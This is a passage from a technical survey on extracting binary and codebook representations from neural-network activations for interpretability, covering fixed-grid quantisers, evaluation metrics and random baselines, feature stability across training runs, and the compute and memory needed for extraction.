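Structure in the symbols can come straight from the videos as well as from the model. Archery takes place outdoors and bowling indoors, as Liu's paper acknowledges, and a codebook for raw pixels might also separate them. Liu argues that a frozen model makes the result easy to interpret, since any structure must come from the model, but the paper's baseline, random noise, can't rule out the videos as the source. Running the same probe on an untrained copy of V-JEPA 2 would be a better control.

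### Codebooks that are fixed grids

Engineers who compress images and video often avoid dead entries by fixing the codebook entries on a regular grid and training only the encoder and decoder.

In lookup-free quantisation, the entries are all vectors of d numbers that are each +1 or −1. With d = 16 there are 65,536 of them, but no search is needed. The squared distance from an encoder output z to an entry s is

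‖z − s‖² = ‖z‖² + d − 2 z · s

and this is smallest when every entry of s has the same sign as the matching entry of z. The nearest entry is simply the sign code of z.

Binary spherical quantisation first scales z to length one and uses entries of ±1/√d, so the codebook also lies on the unit sphere. This limits the error, and for a random direction in many dimensions, the squared distance to the nearest entry is about 0.4. Finite scalar quantisation squeezes each number into a fixed range and rounds it to one of a few levels. Four numbers with 8, 5, 5 and 5 levels give a codebook of 1,000 entries.

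No one seems to have used these quantisers, under these names, to interpret a trained network's activations, but two methods come very close. The entropy-trained binary autoencoder of Cho and colleagues is lookup-free quantisation with a linear encoder and decoder and 0 in place of −1. Each group of four bits in Zheng and colleagues' lookup table is a fixed codebook of 16 entries. Their tests on photographs are probably the best evidence so far that the entries of a fixed grid can have at least weak meanings.

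The penalties differ. Lookup-free quantisation usually rewards using all entries evenly, which pushes each bit towards being on half of the time. This is efficient for compression but would give an interpreter only dense bits. The entropy penalty of Cho and colleagues pushes bits away from this even split. Someone adapting a grid for interpretability would have to change the reward for even use.

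Finite scalar quantisation might suit quantities with a few ordered levels, such as the three-valued signal for list nesting that Gao and colleagues found. One number with three levels could represent this signal directly, whereas a binary code needs two bits.

### An objection from reinforcement learning

Discrete codes do not necessarily become interpretable by themselves, though people often claim that they do. The claim also arises in model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to predict how its environment will respond and uses the predictions to choose its actions. Some of these agents turn what they see into entries from a codebook. *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited* (2024) tested the claim in Crafter, a simple survival game. The codes were inconsistent, had no guarantee of uniqueness and did little to separate concepts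 from one another. The paper suggests that vector quantisation may be fundamentally insufficient for interpretability.

Such results are unsurprising because training optimizes a codebook for reconstruction or prediction, and neither requires each entry to have a single meaning. An entry can cover two concepts that lie close together, or share one concept with another entry.

Later work on language models answers part of this objection. The best evidence for consistency still comes from the finite-state machine experiment, but that experiment predates the objection and used a network trained to work with its codebooks. For frozen models, Garg and colleagues report how often the tokens assigned to a codebook entry come from texts with the same label. In tasks with two labels, the average was 60–76%, above the 50% expected from random assignment, but a typical entry still mixes both labels.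 Liu found that the same clip gave the same symbols in 20 repeated runs, but this would be true of any deterministic model and codebook.

Whether the learned codes are unique remains an open question. Tamkin and colleagues found the same information in several parts of the network, and they found that several states shared one code. Both studies of frozen language models trained their quantisers with three random seeds, but they report only how much the scores varied, not whether each run learned the same concepts.

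A code that selects only one entry cannot separate concepts. If texts vary across ten topics, two sentiments and five styles, each combination needs its own entry, so a complete codebook needs 100 entries where 17 separate features would do. A code that selects several entries avoids this because each entry can represent one property, but it produces too many combinations to interpret one at a time. When Yu and colleagues treated each set of five strongest sparse-autoencoder features as a separate concept, the news articles alone produced 176,251 concepts. An interpreter therefore has to read the entries individually, which only works if each entry means the same thing regardless of which others are selected with it.

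## How can one tell whether an extracted code is good?

A code needs separate tests for reconstruction, interpretability and causal effect, because it can reconstruct activations well even if none of its bits has a clear meaning, and a bit that is easy to describe may have no effect on the network. For most of these tests, there is also a trivial way to score well.

### Does the code preserve the activations?

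The usual measure of reconstruction is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). It divides the average squared reconstruction error by the average squared distance of the activations from their mean x̄:

FVU = (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

The explained variance is 1 − FVU. A perfect reconstruction has an FVU of 0, and a decoder that outputs x̄ for every input has an FVU of 1. For the toy layer with horse, cow, tractor and tram, the two averages are 0.33 and 2.6, so the three bits explain 87% of the variance.

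The squared error alone is hard to interpret because it depends on the scale of the activations. In the compression experiment by Cho and colleagues, the squared error increases from layer 5 to layer 14 even though the cosine similarity, where higher is better, also increases. This is probably because hidden states have larger norms in deeper layers.

Cosine similarity doesn't depend on scale:

cos(x, x̂) = x · x̂ / (‖x‖ ‖x̂‖)

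Cosine similarity can be high even when every word is decoded to the same vector. In the toy layer, decoding every word to the mean vector gives an average cosine similarity of 0.80 but explains none of the variance. Subtracting the mean from x and x̂ before computing the similarity avoids this problem.

FVU has a different weakness. A few directions with large variance can dominate it, while the network's answer depends on a direction with little variance. To check for this, one can run the network with x̂ in place of x and measure how much its prediction loss rises. Researchers often rescale the result:

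loss recovered = (L_zero − L_x̂) / (L_zero − L_x)

Here L_x is the original loss, L_x̂ is the loss with the reconstructions, and L_zero is the loss when all activations are set to zero. Zeroing a layer raises the loss so much that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. For example, adding codebooks raised the loss of Tamkin and colleagues' largest model by a substantial 0.33. If zeroing raised the loss by 7.6, the loss recovered would still be 96%. It is better to report the rise itself and to use the mean activation as the baseline. For a skip-transcoder, the fair baseline is the linear term alone, since it can reduce the error without the bits.

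Even an accurate reconstruction doesn't show that the code contains the right features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial data in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation vector from about 20 of them, with varying strengths. They then trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder, each with the correct number of features and the correct sparsity.

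When some directions were much more common than others, all four autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the directions, while the other three found only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. When all directions were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, a variant that fixes only the average number of active features, found 3 of the 3,200 directions but still explained about 67% of the variance.

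Setting all the strengths to 1 would turn this into a test for binary codes. Cho and colleagues used much easier artificial data, with fewer directions than dimensions and all directions at right angles. They also checked the entropy of the code, not whether the decoder had found the directions.

### How many bits does it take?

In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) treat a sparse autoencoder as a way of sending activations to another person. The description length is the size of the message, which consists of the codes and the decoder needed to read them. If two codes reconstruct the activations equally well, they prefer the one with the shorter description length.

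If L of D features are active and each strength takes B bits, the code for one token takes at most about

L × (B + log₂ D)

bits, because the message has to name each active feature and give its strength. For a public autoencoder for GPT-2 with L = 65, D = 25,000 and B = 7, this is 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 activations directly, at 7 bits each, takes 5,376 bits. The decoder matrix adds about 154 million bits at 8 bits per number, so the autoencoder only saves space after roughly 39,000 tokens. The comparison also favours the autoencoder because its reconstruction is imperfect, as the paper acknowledges.

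A code can also be too sparse. Ayonrinde and colleagues consider a dictionary with one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens and give its description length as 13,993 bits. They multiply the 7 bits for the strength by the 1,999 bits needed to name the entry, but the formula requires adding them, which gives 2,006 bits. This is still more than 1,405 bits, so their conclusion holds, but by a much smaller margin.

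For a binary code, B is zero, so the 65 active features take 950 bits. With the original 1,405 bits, a binary code could have 96 active features. Comparing binary and continuous coders at the same k, as Quirke and colleagues did, therefore gives the continuous coder more bits. A comparison at equal description length would be fairer to binary codes and might narrow the gap in reconstruction, but a person would have to read about 50% more features for every token.

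A code that is always zero has the shortest possible description, so description length is only useful for comparing codes with the same reconstruction error. Ayonrinde and colleagues followed this rule when they compared autoencoders on handwritten digits. The autoencoder with the shortest description had features resembling pen strokes, while sparser ones had features resembling whole digits and denser ones had features resembling small fragments.

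Counting active features is not a good substitute for measuring description length in bits. Suppose features A and B are independent and each is present half the time. A code with one bit for each feature has one active bit on average, and its entropies add up to 2 bits. A code with separate bits for "only A", "only B" and "both" has 0.75 active bits on average, but its entropies add up to 2.43 bits. The second code is therefore sparser but has a longer description length. If A and B nearly always occur together, the second code is better by both measures.

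The total also depends on how one encodes the bits. In the example where poodles and other dogs each made up 10% of the inputs, the summed entropy was lower for "poodle" and "dog, but not a poodle" than for "poodle" and "dog". But one could send the "dog" bit first, and the "poodle" bit only if the input is a dog. This takes 0.92 bits on average, which is the joint entropy of either code, so with ideal encoding one can't use description length to choose between them.

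Dead and dense features are another sign of an uneconomical code. Both depend on the firing rate p, the share of inputs for which a bit is on. Korznikov and colleagues call a feature dead if it fires on fewer than one in a million inputs, and Sun and colleagues call a feature dense if it fires on more than 10%. Estimating low rates requires a lot of text, because a feature that fires on average once in a million tokens has a 37% chance of never firing in a sample of a million. For binary codes, the smaller of p and 1 − p is a better measure, because a bit that is always on carries no more information than one that is always off. Good firing rates are weak evidence that the bits are meaningful, because one can set the thresholds of a random code so that every bit fires on exactly 1% of inputs.

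### Does a description fit the bit?

Most automatic tests use a language model to describe a feature and then check whether the description predicts when the feature fires. In the original method, from 2023, the model is given texts with the feature's strength at each token, writes a description and uses it to predict the strengths in new texts. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. Cho and colleagues object that language models are unreliable with numbers and can favour certain output tokens. This objection is weaker for binary codes, since the model only has to predict 0 or 1.

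The alternative, ComSem, only tests whether a description fits tokens on which the feature was active, so it doesn't penalise overly broad descriptions. "A word in a sentence" would score nearly 1 for any feature. Adding inactive tokens would fix this with little extra work. Individual scores are also imprecise because each feature gets at most eight answers. If a description fits 70% of a feature's tokens, the score will typically be off by 0.16.

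Detection and fuzzing do include inactive examples. In the version used by Quirke and colleagues, a language model writes a description from 40 passages and then judges 100 new ones. The feature fires in 50 of these, and the other 50 are random passages in which it doesn't fire. For detection, the model decides whether the feature fires anywhere in the passage. For fuzzing, it decides whether the feature fires on a highlighted token. The score is

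F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of correct "yes" answers, FP the number of wrong "yes" answers and FN the number of wrong "no" answers. F1 combines precision, the share of "yes" answers that are correct, with recall, the share of active examples that the model recognises.

A model that answers "yes" every time gets an F1 of 0.67 on a balanced test, so scores should be compared with 0.67, not zero. The continuous coder that Quirke and colleagues trained for SmolLM2-1.7B had a detection score of 0.670. The judge may have answered "yes" to almost everything, which would also explain why weighting by frequency didn't change the score.

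Quirke and colleagues chose F1 because features are inactive far more often than they are active. But a balanced test set removes exactly this imbalance. Suppose a feature fires on 0.1% of tokens, and its description gives the right answer for 90% of active tokens and 90% of inactive ones:

| Test set | Correct "yes" answers | Wrong "yes" answers | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 active and 1,000 inactive tokens | 900 | 100 | 0.90 |
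| One million tokens of ordinary text | 900 | 99,900 | 0.009 |

In ordinary text, more than 99% of the tokens that fit the description don't activate the feature. In general, if r is the share of active tokens that fit the description and f is the share of inactive tokens that do, then

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

For precision to reach one half in this example, f would have to fall from 10% to 0.09%. A test with 50 inactive examples can't measure a rate that low. Even if the model makes no mistakes on them, f could plausibly be as high as 6%. It would take about 3,300 inactive examples without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that f is below 0.09%.

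The problem is smaller for detection, because a passage is more likely to contain a firing than a single token is. If firings were independent, a 256-token passage would contain at least one 23% of the time, and the precision in the example would be 0.72. In practice firings tend to cluster, so fewer passages would contain one.

Some papers instead report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that the judge rates a random active example higher than a random inactive one. Random guessing scores 0.5. AUROC doesn't depend on how common active examples are, so it can't reveal the base-rate problem either.

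The choice of inactive examples also matters. As with the "search" feature, random passages can be too easy to reject. Near misses, such as passages that contain the word but don't activate the feature, are a much harder test.

When averaging over features, one can weight each score sᵢ by the feature's firing rate pᵢ:

weighted score = Σ pᵢsᵢ / Σ pᵢ

This average needs a larger sample of features than the unweighted one. Quirke and colleagues scored 100 features per layer. If 99 of those each fire on 0.1% of tokens and the other fires on 50%, that one feature has 83% of the weight. Scoring all the dense features and sampling only from the rare ones could reduce the noise.

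### Does the network use the bit?

One can intervene on a bit in three ways, which change the reconstruction by different amounts. If the bit is on with probability p and has decoder vector v, switching it off wherever it is on changes the reconstruction by an expected squared distance of p‖v‖², switching it on wherever it is off by (1 − p)‖v‖², and flipping it on every input by ‖v‖². For a feature that fires on 0.1% of tokens, the expected squared distance is a thousand times as large for flipping as for switching off, so comparing their effects on the loss would mostly compare the sizes of the interventions. Göring and colleagues' experiments have a similar problem, because their sign flips moved the activations further per neuron than their random magnitudes did.

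A good control adds a different vector of the same length to the activations on the same inputs. The vector can be random, but another feature's vector, rescaled to that length, is a stricter control because the network may barely respond to directions in which its activations rarely vary. If the control has the same effect, the effect isn't specific to the feature.

When Quirke and colleagues removed groups of features, they matched the groups by number of firings. This isn't enough, because the decoder vectors of their transcoders can have any length, so the changes may still have differed in size. Differences in size are simple to correct for with a binary code, because a feature adds the same vector every time it fires.

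Cho and colleagues build a steering vector by averaging the codes for 512 prompts with solved examples and for 512 without, subtracting one average from the other, keeping the 256 largest differences and decoding them. Two autoencoders can produce steering vectors of different lengths at the same nominal injection strength, so a fair comparison of their steering effects should use vectors of equal length.

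A feature can affect the loss even if its description is wrong. RAVEL, a more specific test, replaces part of the code for "Paris" with the corresponding part of the code for "Tokyo". The model should then say that Paris is in Japan but that people there still speak French. The score averages how often the intended change happens and how often the other facts stay the same. A trained mask selects the features to replace, so the test evaluates groups of features rather than single ones.

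Switching off one bit at a time can also miss information the network depends on, because if two bits carry the same information, switching off either one alone may have no effect. Switching off both together would show that the network depends on it.

### Would another training run find the same features?

Autoencoders start from random weights, and their features have no fixed order, so one has to match the features of two runs before comparing them. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, use the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs features one-to-one to maximize the average cosine similarity. They run it once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors. A feature counts as shared if it gets the same counterpart both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

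Two autoencoders with 131,000 features each, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. On the much smaller Pythia 160M, two autoencoders with 32,000 features shared 42%, and even with nine runs, about 35% of features appeared in only one. More features or more active features per token lowered the overlap, while longer training raised it. Features that appeared in only one run had lower description scores on average, but some scored very well, so a good description doesn't guarantee that a feature will appear in another run.

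Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimate a reappearance probability for each feature:

p̂ᵢ = (number of other runs with a decoder vector at cosine similarity 0.7 or more) / (number of other runs)

Researchers trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. The average probability that a feature reappeared in another run was about 0.75, and most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The cosine similarity required for a match is far above chance, since a random direction in GPT-2's 768 dimensions typically has a similarity of about 0.14 to the closest of 16,384 other random directions.

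The unstable features differed from run to run, but together they covered much the same subspace. This suggests that the runs describe the same part of the activation space with different sets of vectors, much as two codes can fit poodles and other dogs equally well. A low reappearance probability is therefore evidence against a particular feature, but not against there being structure in that part of the space.

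Unstable features also seem to matter less. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one, which more than made up for the difference. Removing the stable features still did much more damage. But stable features were also more likely to have large activations, so the test doesn't fully separate a feature's importance from the size of the change caused by removing it.

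Matching binary codes requires a few changes. Cosine similarity ignores length, but a binary feature always adds its whole vector, so v and 2v are different features. If the code can contain flipped bits, a cosine similarity near −1 should also count as a match. One can also compare two bits directly by running both encoders on the same inputs:

overlap = (inputs for which both bits are on) / (inputs for which at least one is on)

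Counting the inputs on which the bits agree would be misleading, because two bits that each fire on 0.1% of inputs, but never together, still agree on 99.8% of them.

### How well would a random code do?

A test of a code should give clearly worse results when the network has learned nothing. Heap et al. checked this by training TopK autoencoders on randomised versions of the Pythia language models, which have up to 6.9 billion parameters. In many settings, the fuzzing scores were close to those for the trained models, especially at larger sizes. They fell to near chance only when every token received fresh random noise as its input vector.

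A random network still passes on information about which token it received, so an autoencoder can find real features for single tokens in it. Heap et al. could partly distinguish the two cases by the entropy of the tokens on which a feature fires:

−Σ q_t log₂ q_t

where q_t is token t's share of the feature's total activation, or for a binary feature, its share of the firings. In trained models the entropy rose in deeper layers, as features responded to a wider range of tokens, while in randomised models it stayed low.

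Korznikov and colleagues keep the trained network and randomise part of the autoencoder. A frozen decoder or encoder keeps its random starting weights throughout training. A "soft-frozen" decoder can change, but each vector must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. The results below are for Gemma-2-2B. The first row is for a JumpReLU autoencoder, and the others are for BatchTopK autoencoders.

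| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Sparse probing with one feature | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| RAVEL | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The paper concludes that the baselines match trained autoencoders. This is mostly true of the soft-frozen baseline, but that baseline still has plenty of room to learn. A vector that starts at right angles to a feature can turn until its cosine similarity with the feature is 0.6 and still satisfy the constraint, whereas random vectors in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. Trained autoencoders do better than the fully frozen baseline on explained variance and RAVEL.

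Sparse probing barely distinguishes trained sparse autoencoders from ones with random features. Korznikov and colleagues explain that with tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with any given concept by chance. A binary code's probing score should therefore be compared with that of a random code.

For binary codes, the frozen-encoder baseline is easy to build. It encodes activations with random hyperplanes and trains only the decoder. One can set the thresholds so that its bits fire at the same rates as those of the trained code.

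Another control is to shuffle each column of a table of bits separately, which preserves every bit's firing rate but removes any tendency of bits to fire together. A group of bits that recurs as often in the shuffled table as in the original is due to chance. For an autoencoder, one can shuffle each neuron's activations across inputs in the same way and retrain. In the residual stream, where the axes may mean nothing, random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the activations are a better control.

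Quirke et al. ran detection, fuzzing and SAEBench's sparse probing on binary skip-transcoders, and Cho et al. ran ComSem on their binary autoencoder. Neither paper reports feature matching across seeds, RAVEL, or tests with random networks or frozen weights. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov et al., Heap et al. and Korznikov et al. apply such tests only to continuous codes. Quirke et al. trained several of their coders with three seeds, so matching features across those seeds would be an easy first step.

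### A minimal protocol

The following steps use data that was not used to train the code. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training the random baselines on the same data and with the same settings as the code, then looking at the gap between the code and the baselines on each measure separately instead of giving one overall verdict.

| Step | What a good result establishes | What it can't establish |
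|---|---|---|
| 1. Measure the FVU and the rise in the network's loss, with the mean activation as the baseline | The code keeps most of the variance and most of what the network needs for its predictions | That the bits correspond to features the network uses |
| 2. Compare description lengths at equal error, and plot the firing rates | The code is concise and has few dead or dense bits | That the bits have a meaning, or that no other code is equally short |
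| 3. Test descriptions on active tokens and several thousand inactive ones, including near misses, and calculate precision at the real firing rate | The description predicts when the bit fires in ordinary text | That the network uses the bit |
| 4. Switch bits off and on, with changes of the same size as controls | The network's output depends on this vector in particular | That the description is right, or that bits without an effect carry nothing useful |
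| 5. Train at least three codes from different seeds and match their features | The features don't depend on the starting weights | That they are the network's own features, since the method could produce the same artefact every time |
| 6. Repeat the earlier steps with a random encoder, and the steps that make sense for it with a randomly initialised network | The trained code captures something that the random ones lack | Which individual features account for the difference |

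## What hardware does the extraction need?

For a language model with about a billion parameters, one consumer graphics processor (GPU) can handle the whole extraction, and a laptop can search the finished codes. The extraction has four stages: running the network on text, storing its activations, fitting a code and searching the codewords. The limit at each stage may be arithmetic speed, memory capacity or memory bandwidth (the amount of data the memory can deliver per second).

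Our example uses 10 million tokens of text and one layer of Llama 3.2-1B, whose hidden states have 2,048 entries. Quirke and colleagues recorded their features' activations over the same number of tokens. The table gives assumed round figures for three kinds of machine, and real machines may differ from these by a factor of two or three. An operation is one multiplication or addition, and the GPU figures are for 16-bit numbers.

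| Machine | Operations per second | Memory | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop CPU | 2 × 10¹¹ | 32 GB | 50 GB/s |
| Consumer GPU | 5 × 10¹³ | 24 GB | 1,000 GB/s |
| Data-centre GPU | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 80 GB | 3,000 GB/s |

Sizes and times without a named source are calculated from these figures. Measured values are given with the names of the researchers who measured them.

### Running the network

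A network uses each weight for one multiplication and one addition per token. Llama 3.2-1B has about 1.24 billion weights, so processing 10 million tokens takes 2.5 × 10¹⁶ operations. This takes about a minute on the data-centre GPU, 8 minutes on the consumer GPU and 34 hours on the laptop. Attention adds a few per cent for texts of about 1,000 tokens.

Arithmetic speed limits extraction, as long as the GPU processes many tokens together, because it can read each weight from memory once and use it for the whole batch. The data-centre GPU can do about 130 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so it needs at least 130 tokens per batch to stay busy. Memory bandwidth often limits a chatbot, which generates its answer one token at a time. Extraction avoids this because the text already exists, so the GPU can process many of its tokens at once.

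Memory capacity limits which networks the hardware can run. At two bytes per weight, Llama 3.2-1B takes 2.5 GB, while a model with 70 billion parameters takes 140 GB and needs at least two data-centre GPUs. The program can reduce computation by stopping at the layer of interest. In Llama 3.2-1B, stopping after layer 8 of 16 saves about 60% of the arithmetic, because it skips both the remaining layers and the final step that scores every possible next token.

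### Storing the activations

| Format | Bytes per token | 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 numbers of 32 bits | 8,192 | 82 GB |
| 2,048 numbers of 16 bits | 4,096 | 41 GB |
| Code of 8,192 bits | 1,024 | 10 GB |
| Sign code of 2,048 bits | 256 | 2.6 GB |
| 32 active features out of 8,192, stored as indices | 52 | 0.5 GB |
| One entry from a codebook of 400 | 2 | 0.02 GB |

An index into 8,192 features takes 13 bits, so listing the active features saves space if fewer than about 630 of them are on.

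The sizes for the binary codes assume bit packing, which stores eight bits in each byte. Programming libraries usually give every true-or-false value a whole byte, so without packing the sign codes would take 20 GB instead of 2.6 GB. The threshold for sign codes is always zero, so a program can write the bits while the network runs, without storing the real-valued activations.

Fitting an autoencoder requires the real-valued activations, which can be stored or recomputed. If training makes only one pass over the data, storing them saves no computation, because the network has to run once anyway. Quirke and colleagues trained their coders on 10 billion tokens. For SmolLM2-1.7B, whose hidden states also have 2,048 entries, storing the input and output of one MLP for that many tokens would take 82 TB. Running the model on those tokens takes about a day on one data-centre GPU, and the same run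 can supply activations for training coders on several layers.

Storing the vectors is better than recomputing them if training makes repeated passes over the data. A solid-state drive that delivers 3 GB per second can read a stored vector in 1.4 microseconds, whereas recomputing it takes 6 microseconds on the data-centre GPU and 50 microseconds on the consumer GPU. The difference grows with the size of the network. If the data don't fit on the drive, one can keep a buffer of about a million vectors (4 GB) from many texts, train on batches drawn from it at random, and keep refilling it. The batches should be random because neighbouring tokens in a text have related hidden states.

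### Two claims about compression

Packing makes 32-bit numbers 32 times smaller and 16-bit numbers 16 times smaller. The thesis *Binarized activations for post-hoc interpretability and representation analysis in deep neural networks* claims a factor of 60, which is more than packing alone can achieve with 32-bit numbers. The abstract doesn't give the original format, and the full text is under embargo. If the format was 64 bits, packing gives a factor of 64, which some overhead could reduce to 60. If it was 32 bits, each activation must take up 0.53 bits on average. This is possible with further compression if most neurons are usually off, since a bit that is on for 12% of inputs has an entropy of 0.53 bits. Either way, packing activations that are already stored as 16-bit numbers should make them about 16 times smaller.

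The compression figures from Cho and colleagues are also inconsistent. They say they compressed 117,864 vectors, which would take 966 MB as 32-bit numbers, but they report an original size of 16,713 MB. If the count is right, the compressed versions are 15–28% of the original size, not 0.8–1.6%.

### Training an autoencoder

An autoencoder with 2,048 inputs and 8,192 code bits has two matrices of 16.8 million weights each. Encoding and decoding a vector takes 67 million operations, and computing the gradients takes about twice as many, for a total of 2 × 10⁸ operations per vector per pass. For 10 million vectors, this gives:

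| Task | Operations | Laptop CPU | Consumer GPU | Data-centre GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train for 1 pass | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 2.8 hours | 40 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Train for 200 passes | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 23 days | 2.2 hours | 17 minutes |
| Train for 2,000 passes | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 8 months | 22 hours | 2.8 hours |
| Encode all vectors once | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 28 minutes | 7 seconds | 1 second |

To extract features, Cho and colleagues trained with 200 passes over 6.6 million hidden states, which takes about 13 times as many operations as running the network on the corresponding tokens. Their default of 2,000 passes takes about 160 times as many operations as running the network, but they used it only for their entropy experiments, with 52,428 artificial vectors or 209,715 hidden states per autoencoder.

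The ratio is different again in their experiment on entropy and token position. To record the 1,024th token of 262,144 texts, the network has to process 268 million tokens, which takes about eight times as many operations as training one autoencoder. However, one run supplies the activations for every layer and position. Training all 176 autoencoders, one for each combination of 16 layers and 11 positions, takes about 22 times as many operations as the run.

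### The cost of the covariance penalty

These figures leave out the covariance penalty, which compares every pair of bits. For a code of m bits, computing the covariances takes 2m² operations per vector, and the gradient takes another 2m² to 4m², depending on the software. At 8,192 bits, the penalty adds 2.7–4.0 × 10⁸ operations per vector, or 1.3 to 2 times as many as the rest of the training. At 65,536 bits, it adds 11 to 16 times as many as the rest.

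Memory is a harder limit. The covariance matrix has m² entries, so with 32-bit numbers it takes 0.27 GB at 8,192 bits and 17 GB at 65,536. Training usually has to hold two or three of these matrices at once, and at 65,536 bits they don't fit on the consumer GPU. The wider autoencoder needs only about 4 GB, including its gradients and optimiser state.

Penalising the squares of the covariances instead of their absolute values would avoid the large matrix. Let B be the table of bits for a batch of n vectors, with each column's average subtracted. The sum of the squared covariances over all pairs is then

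‖BᵀB‖² / n² = ‖BBᵀ‖² / n²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. BᵀB has m² entries, but BBᵀ has only n². For a batch of 512 it takes 1 MB, however wide the code is. One still has to subtract each bit's covariance with itself, which is easy. This changes what training rewards, though, because squares punish a few large covariances more than many small ones.

Memory bandwidth can also be the limit when batches are small. After every batch, the Adam optimiser reads and rewrites all the weights and two running averages for each. In the 8,192-bit example, this moves about 0.9 GB of data. That takes the data-centre GPU 0.3 milliseconds, about as long as the autoencoder's arithmetic on 512 vectors. Quirke and colleagues used batches of about a million tokens, for which the time spent moving this data is negligible.

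A binary sparse coder can skip much of the arithmetic. If 32 of 8,192 features are on, the decoder only adds up 32 vectors, and the gradient only reaches the selected features. That leaves little more than the encoder's 34 million operations per vector, about a sixth of the full number. This reduction requires special GPU code that skips the inactive features efficiently.

### Finding the nearest codebook entry

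Vector quantisation has to find the entry e closest to each vector z. The squared distance is

‖z − e‖² = ‖z‖² − 2 z · e + ‖e‖²

The first term is the same for every entry, and the last can be computed in advance, so most of the work is a matrix multiplication. With 400 entries of width 2,048, the multiplication takes 1.6 million operations per vector, and the laptop can assign 10 million stored vectors in about 80 seconds. With 10,000 entries, the laptop takes 34 minutes. On a GPU, the arithmetic for 400 entries takes a second or less, so reading the 41 GB of vectors from the drive limits the speed.

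Memory use stays manageable if the vectors are processed in batches, with the nearest codebook entries found for each batch before the next one starts. A common mistake is to compute all the distances first, which would take 400 GB for 10 million vectors and 10,000 entries.

Hierarchical clustering can't avoid this memory use so easily because it needs the distances between the vectors themselves. At 8 bytes per distance, 200,000 vectors need 160 GB, which accounts for most of the 229 GB that Yu and colleagues measured. 500,000 vectors would need 1 TB, and 10 million would need 400 TB.

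Their vector quantiser took 9 minutes for 500,000 vectors on an H100, a data-centre GPU. One training pass of their model over that many vectors takes about 3 × 10¹³ operations, or less than a tenth of a second at the assumed speed. Unless the quantiser made thousands of passes, the GPU probably spent most of the 9 minutes on something other than arithmetic, such as loading data or starting many small calculations. The method's memory use peaked at 2.5 GB, so it would also fit on a consumer GPU.

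### Comparing codewords

Computing the Hamming distance between two packed codewords takes two steps per 64-bit word. An XOR instruction writes a 1 wherever the codewords differ, and a bit count instruction counts the ones. For "horse" (110) and "tractor" (011) from the toy example, XOR gives 101, so the distance is 2. A sign code of 2,048 bits fills 32 words. Some CPUs have vector instructions that process 512 bits at once, so they can process the code in four chunks instead of 32.

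To find the codewords closest to a single query, the laptop has to read all 10 million of them, or 2.6 GB, which takes about 0.05 seconds. Memory bandwidth is the limit because a few processor cores can count bits faster than the memory delivers them. The original activations wouldn't fit in the laptop's memory, and reading them from the drive would take 14 seconds.

With many queries, the processor can compare each codeword it loads with every query, so arithmetic speed becomes the limit. Comparing every pair among 10 million codewords takes 5 × 10¹³ comparisons. A laptop with eight cores, each handling 3 billion machine words per second, would need about 19 hours, or a few hours with 512-bit instructions. Storing all the distances at two bytes each would take 100 TB, so the program should keep only each codeword's nearest neighbours.

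Göring and colleagues don't use XOR. They store each sign code as a vector of −1s and +1s and compute dot products. For codes s and t of D bits,

Hamming distance = (D − s · t) / 2

Doing all 5 × 10¹³ comparisons this way, with ordinary arithmetic, would take the laptop 12 days and the data-centre GPU about 9 minutes. Packing is therefore useful on such a GPU mainly because it lets more codewords fit in memory.

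Shortening the codes by random projection also reduces the hardware needed. For whole-network sign codes of 10,000 to 100,000 bits, the appendix of Göring and colleagues gives the projected length as 2,048 bits in one part and as 512 bits, averaged over five projections, in another. The normalised Hamming distance is typically off by about 0.01 at 2,048 bits and 0.02 at 512.

A program can find near-duplicate codewords without comparing every pair. If two codewords differ in at most 31 bits and each is cut into 32 pieces, at least one piece must be identical in both. The program can therefore store the pieces in a table and compare only codewords that share a piece. This stops working well if the nearest neighbours differ in hundreds of bits.

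People interpreting a network often want to compare features rather than inputs. Packing the table by column is better for this, because each feature then has its own string of 10 million bits (1.25 MB). Taking the AND of two strings and counting the 1s gives the number of inputs for which both features are on. With eight cores, the laptop could do this for all 34 million pairs of 8,192 features in about 4 minutes.

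### Which GPUs support one-bit matrix operations?

NVIDIA's GPUs have special units for multiplying matrices, called tensor cores. Some generations can use them on packed bits, combining many codewords at once by XOR or AND and counting the ones. AND is enough to get the Hamming distance:

distance = (ones in a) + (ones in b) − 2 × (ones in both)

For "horse" and "tractor", this is 2 + 2 − 2 = 2.

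JackAKirk (2022), in *Fixed sm version for .and bmma operator*, quotes NVIDIA's documentation as requiring "sm_80 or higher" for the AND version of the bmma instruction. sm_80 is the Ampere generation, so this should include the later Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. But a GPU that accepts the instruction doesn't necessarily have a circuit for it, because a compiler can substitute a series of slower instructions.

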